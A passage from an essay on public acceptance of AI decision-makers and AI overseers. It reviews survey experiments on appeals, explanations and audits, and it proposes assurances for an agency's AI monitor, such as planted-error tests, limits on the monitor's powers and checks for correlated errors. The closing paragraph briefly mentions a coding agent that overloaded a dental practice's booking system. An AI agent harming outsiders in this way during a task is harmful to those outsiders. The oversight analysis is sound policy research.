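These results suggest that people value human involvement and appeals for more than protection from mistakes. Applicants may also want someone to treat them with respect and listen to them. But respondents knew only that an appeal was available, not how often appeals succeeded. They may have assumed that a company with a careless system would also handle appeals carelessly, or that a company offering appeals had a better system than the stated error rate suggested. Either assumption could have hidden an interest in correcting errors.

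The less people value an appeal for correcting errors, the less an AI reviewer could win them over by being accurate.

### Can recourse replace a human decider?

An appeal and a human option from the start add up to 28.5 points, slightly more than the average of 27.2 for human involvement. With the explanation and the audit, the total is 48.1. An employer might therefore seem able to make up for letting AI decide alone by offering recourse (ways for applicants to challenge or avoid the AI's decision).

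Adding effects like this gives only a rough answer. Combining the published averages for the worst possible system, in which AI decides alone, wrongly rejects 30% and offers none of the four features, gives a predicted chance of being chosen of about −6%. A probability can't be negative, so the effects must shrink somewhere as they accumulate. They may also overlap. An applicant who has asked for a human from the start may care less about having a second human review a rejection. But an appeal added about 2.5 points more when a person was already involved, though this difference too was not significant in the alternative model.

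Both forms of recourse in the experiment lead to a person, though human involvement is delayed or optional. The results suggest that employers can make up for not having a human decide by letting applicants reach a person later. The findings don't support sending appeals to a second AI system, and research on appeals suggests that many people would like that less.

Optional human review could save a lot of work, but it does little for people who never ask for it, as Australia's robo-debt scheme showed. Appeals in the experiment were also free and effortless, whereas real appeals take time and some applicants would not bother.

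People can also choose a system without regarding it as legitimate. When asked separately whether an employer that uses AI in hiring has the right to decide this way, respondents gave an average rating of 2.85 on a five-point scale, just below the midpoint. Their intention to apply to such employers was higher, at 3.24. An employer therefore can't conclude from a large number of applications that applicants accept its methods.

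### Why Germans seemed to prefer results

Research on government algorithms partly matches the results of the hiring experiment. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) had 1,213 US adults each judge five proposals for using an algorithm in a government programme. The proposals varied in nine ways. Respondents found them more acceptable when people affected would get notice, an explanation and a hearing, and when a human took part in the decision. Accuracy had the largest effect on how efficient respondents thought the programme would be, while the policy area had the largest effect on how fair and acceptable they found it.

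Two German conjoint experiments with more than 3,000 participants seem to indicate the opposite. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception* concludes that people readily give up transparency and stakeholder involvement for small gains in effectiveness. Participants chose one of two algorithms for predicting burglaries or skin cancer, or no algorithm. The algorithms differed in running costs, whether stakeholders had a say in the design, who could examine how they worked, and the share of burglaries or cancers they predicted.

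The researchers estimated a utility, *U*, for each algorithm. Leaving aside the option of no algorithm, the probability of choosing algorithm A over algorithm B is

P(A) = e^(U_A) / (e^(U_A) + e^(U_B))

In the first experiment, which covered only burglaries, each extra percentage point of burglaries predicted added about 0.15 to an algorithm's utility. The public also cared about transparency. Letting the police see how the algorithm worked added about 0.68, the same as predicting 4.5 more percentage points of burglaries. If a transparent algorithm predicted 10% of burglaries and an otherwise identical opaque one predicted 15%, about 48% of choices would go to the transparent one and 52% to the opaque one.

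The gains in effectiveness were not that small, either. The algorithms in this experiment predicted between 5% and 15% of burglaries, so a gain of 4.5 points could nearly double the correct predictions. In the second experiment, participants who saw algorithms that predicted 85% to 95% of cases valued transparency as much as a gain of more than 6 points. An improvement from 90% to 96% would cut missed cancers by more than half.

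People in both countries gave moderate weight to an assurance about the system as a whole. American job seekers valued an independent audit about as much as a 5-point cut in wrongful rejections, and Germans valued expert testing of an algorithm as much as roughly 4 to 6 points of effectiveness. The measures are different, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence. The options in Germany did not include the features that American job seekers valued more, such as an appeal or a human decision.

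The German participants also had a different role from the job seekers, who imagined the system rejecting them. The Germans judged a public service that might protect them from burglary or cancer and would cost their household €6 to €18 a year. They saw how many real cases each algorithm caught, but not how many false alarms it raised. They had little reason to think about someone police might stop because of a wrong prediction. If the survey had described such a person and offered them an appeal, effectiveness might have mattered less.

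Personal stakes can matter more than accuracy in other settings too. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a survey of American consumers, found that their choices between human and algorithmic decision-makers depended even more on the costs or benefits to them than on relative accuracy. *Algorithms in the public sector*, by Wenzelburger, König and colleagues, found that acceptance of an algorithm depended much less on its performance than on how important the problem was to people personally and whether they trusted the organisation using it.

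*Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, by Bansak and Paulson, found that respondents gave each measure of performance a similar relative weight whether a human or an algorithm made the decision. When performance was equal, they preferred humans on average, but this preference came from a group who expected humans to do better in the real world. Another group expected the opposite and preferred algorithms. Good test results might persuade some people in the first group if they believed the results would hold up outside the test.

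This suggests that the public may judge an AI monitor mainly by its results when it protects everyone, for example by checking a cancer-screening system for missed cases. An AI reviewer that can uphold a decision to refuse someone benefits would need individual assurances as well. Neither prediction has been tested on an AI overseer.

### Reasons that fit the case

Henning and Langenbach (2024) compared several kinds of explanation in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*. They showed 4,250 people in Germany letters with official decisions about moving a refugee, allocating a daycare place or admitting a student. Each letter either had an official's signature or said that the decision was fully automated. One version of each letter gave no reason. The others cited the applicable regulations, stated the general rule, explained why the rule led to this result, or explained what would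 have changed it.

The table shows average fairness on a seven-point scale compared with a human decision without reasons, after adjusting for participants' characteristics.

| What the letter gave | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 0.00 | −0.58 |
| A reference to "applicable regulations" | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| The general rule | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| The rule and what caused this result | +0.82 | +0.64 |
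| The rule and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 |

An automated decision with individual reasons scored higher than a human decision without them. Individual reasons also reduced the gap between human and automated decisions from 0.58 points to about 0.2. The remaining gap was no longer statistically significant in the refugee and university cases. In the daycare case, it was smaller but still clear.

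This suggests that an agency could make automated decisions considerably more acceptable without having a person make each one. But even the reference to regulations, which told applicants nothing useful, raised the fairness rating of an automated decision by 0.3 points. A letter saying that "an independent AI audit confirmed this decision" might be just as uninformative and have a similar effect.

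The participants also had no way to check whether the reasons were correct. They might have rated a letter as fair if it said the hotel worker was refused because of a monthly income of $2,000, even though the worker earned nothing in January. Researchers could test whether people notice such faults by including some letters with visible mistakes.

### Who should stand behind the overseer

Wenzelburger and colleagues' result about trust in organisations suggests that people may care as much about who runs an AI overseer as about what it does. Researchers have surveyed the public about whom they would trust to govern AI, but not about whom they would trust to run an AI overseer.

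*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 2,000 US adults from March and April 2025. On a 10-point scale, 78% rated the importance of having a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 48% rated it 10. Respondents agreed much less about who should be in charge. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, they most often answered "none of the above". Among those who chose a type of organisation, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership, ahead of private firms or the US government alone.

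Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some respondents may have distrusted every option. The question was also about managing and operating AI rather than overseeing it, and a respondent could want a company to run a system and a public body to oversee it. The answers did not include an AI overseer, so the survey can't show whether people would accept one controlled by an organisation they trust.

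Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked more directly about authority. In their December 2025 conjoint experiment, 14,239 respondents in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US chose between proposals for regulating AI that put either governments or technology firms in charge. Respondents preferred government authority by only about 3 percentage points, compared with 12 points for putting safety ahead of innovation.

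The modest preference for governments over firms was significant in China, Germany, the UK and the US but not in India or South Africa, and Brazilians slightly preferred firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people may be more open to private authority where the state is less able to govern complex technology. Across all countries, respondents preferred governments in policing and warfare but had no clear preference in the workplace. Having a government agency run an employer's AI overseer might therefore not make it much more acceptable.

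Most Americans want AI companies to follow rules set by others. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing harm (33%). This suggests that people may worry at least as much about who owns an AI overseer as about its being a machine. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Americans most trusted independent experts outside government and industry to regulate AI.

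This enthusiasm for independence can be consistent with the low value that job seekers placed on an independent audit, because nearly everyone can say in a poll that they want something without saying how much they want it. Respondents in the Quinnipiac poll did not have to choose between safety standards and an appeal, whereas the job seekers had to make such trade-offs and were thinking about their own applications. An audit for bias can make hiring fairer for a whole group without helping a particular applicant who was wrongly rejected.

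The German experiments also raise doubts about how much independence adds. Participants valued an algorithm about equally whether the organisation using it could see how it worked or independent experts had tested it thoroughly. However, the researchers' example of independent experts was people who work for the government, and participants may not have considered them very independent of the police. A better test for AI overseers would compare an audit by the vendor with one by an outside body that the public trusts.

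### Building distrust into the arrangement

Organisations can also earn trust by making it hard for anyone to abuse or neglect oversight. Laux borrows this idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argues that democracies encourage trust by building distrust into their institutions. Voters can feel safer giving a government power because elections and courts limit the damage it can do. Laux turns this into six principles for human oversight of AI, mainly in the public sector. The table adapts them to AI overseers.

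| Principle | For a human overseer | For an AI overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Evidence that the person can do the job | Results on planted errors, including kinds the vendor did not choose |
| Periodic mandates | Rotation of auditors, so that they don't depend on one client | A regular change of vendor or model, with new tests each time |
| Collective decisions | Several people with different experience | Several models with different blind spots, and a rule for when they disagree |
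| Limited competence of institutions | Powers divided between overseers | An overseer that cannot set its own threshold or extend its own powers |
| Justiciability and accountability | Appeals, and possibly liability for the overseer | Appeals to someone outside both systems, and liability for whoever deploys them |
| Transparency | Disclosure of whether human review is real and how well it works | Disclosure that AI does the checking, what it examines and what it tends to miss |

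According to Laux, overseers may fail because they lack the competence to spot mistakes or because they have the wrong incentives, such as an auditor's wish to be hired again. For an AI overseer, the principles on incentives should apply to the vendor and the organisation that uses the overseer. Changing the model would achieve little if the same vendor kept choosing which test results to publish.

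Competence is harder to assure, and Laux notes that rotation can reduce it because a new auditor needs time to gain experience. A new AI overseer can start work at once, but the organisation won't know which errors the overseer misses until after testing. If the organisation changes models every few months, it may spend much of its time relying on an overseer whose weaknesses it barely knows.

Groups can judge more competently than individuals if their members make different mistakes. Laux points out that two people are usually too few to gain from combining their judgments and suggests adding a third. Suppose three AI overseers each misjudge 10% of cases, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in only 2.8% of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, so the two extra overseers create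 an appearance of agreement without improving accuracy.

Laux also wants organisations to disclose when human oversight relies on AI, along with the methods and data involved. A benefits letter should not simply call an official "a reviewer" if that official approves whatever an AI monitor recommends. Disclosure might lower acceptance, since people tend to prefer human involvement, but acceptance that depends on hiding the AI's role would be a poor basis for legitimacy.

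The six principles describe what would make oversight trustworthy, which is not always what makes people trust it. Explanations (transparency) and appeals (accountability) have raised acceptance in experiments. No comparable evidence shows whether the public would value regular changes of vendor, limits on an AI overseer's powers or a panel of different models. People may never have thought about these safeguards, so a survey would have to explain the failures they prevent.

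### A set of assurances for an AI overseer

The benefits agency could use these findings to decide what to promise claimants if it keeps both the AI system that decides claims and the AI monitor that checks them. In the table, "tested" means researchers have measured people's preferences about an assurance when an algorithm was a possible reviewer. "Inferred" means the evidence is about AI decision-makers or comes from general surveys. "Untested" means neither kind of evidence is available on whether the assurance raises acceptance.

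| Assurance | Status for AI overseers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides every appeal and can reject the rule that both systems applied | Tested for appeals, except for the power to reject the rule | Lyons and colleagues' respondents preferred human reviewers |
| Claimants can give their side and get an answer within ten working days | Tested for appeals, though not with this deadline | The same respondents valued taking part and a quick result |
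| Claimants can ask for a person before the first decision | Inferred | Worth 12.9 points to job seekers |
| Every refusal states the rule, the figures and how the agency calculated them | Inferred | Individual reasons greatly reduced the fairness gap in Germany |
| The agency publishes how many planted errors the monitor misses, including errors about seasonal earnings | Inferred | People valued lower error rates, but those were the decision-maker's |
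| An outside body sets the standard and audits both systems | Inferred | Strong support in polls, but a small effect on job seekers' choices |
| A named official answers for both systems and can suspend them | Inferred, with weak evidence | People in China slightly preferred officials to AI as account givers |
| The monitor can reopen a refusal but cannot block an appeal or a payment | Untested | A limit on the harm that the monitor can do |
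| The monitor comes from a different developer, and the agency measures which errors both systems share | Untested | A safeguard against correlated error |
| Three successful appeals for the same reason suspend all similar refusals | Untested | Protection for claimants who do not appeal |

The last three could all help claimants who never appeal, so the agency should not drop them just because there is no evidence that they are popular.

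The order in which the agency introduces these assurances also matters. It could publish better reasons almost immediately, since both systems already use the figures. Human appeals need staff, and the agency should have the appeals process in place before it lets the monitor close any files. If it later reduces human review in stages, it could keep the right to an appeal throughout, because the hiring experiment gives no evidence that people value an appeal less when a system makes fewer errors.

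A company whose AI monitor watches only its own coding agent could offer fewer assurances. The monitor doesn't decide anyone's application, so the company mainly needs tests with planted commands, limits on the monitor's powers and someone who answers for failures. If the agent can affect outsiders, as it did when it overloaded the dental practice's booking system, the company should also give them a person to contact and a way to claim compensation. In experiments, researchers have not yet asked people in that position what they would want.
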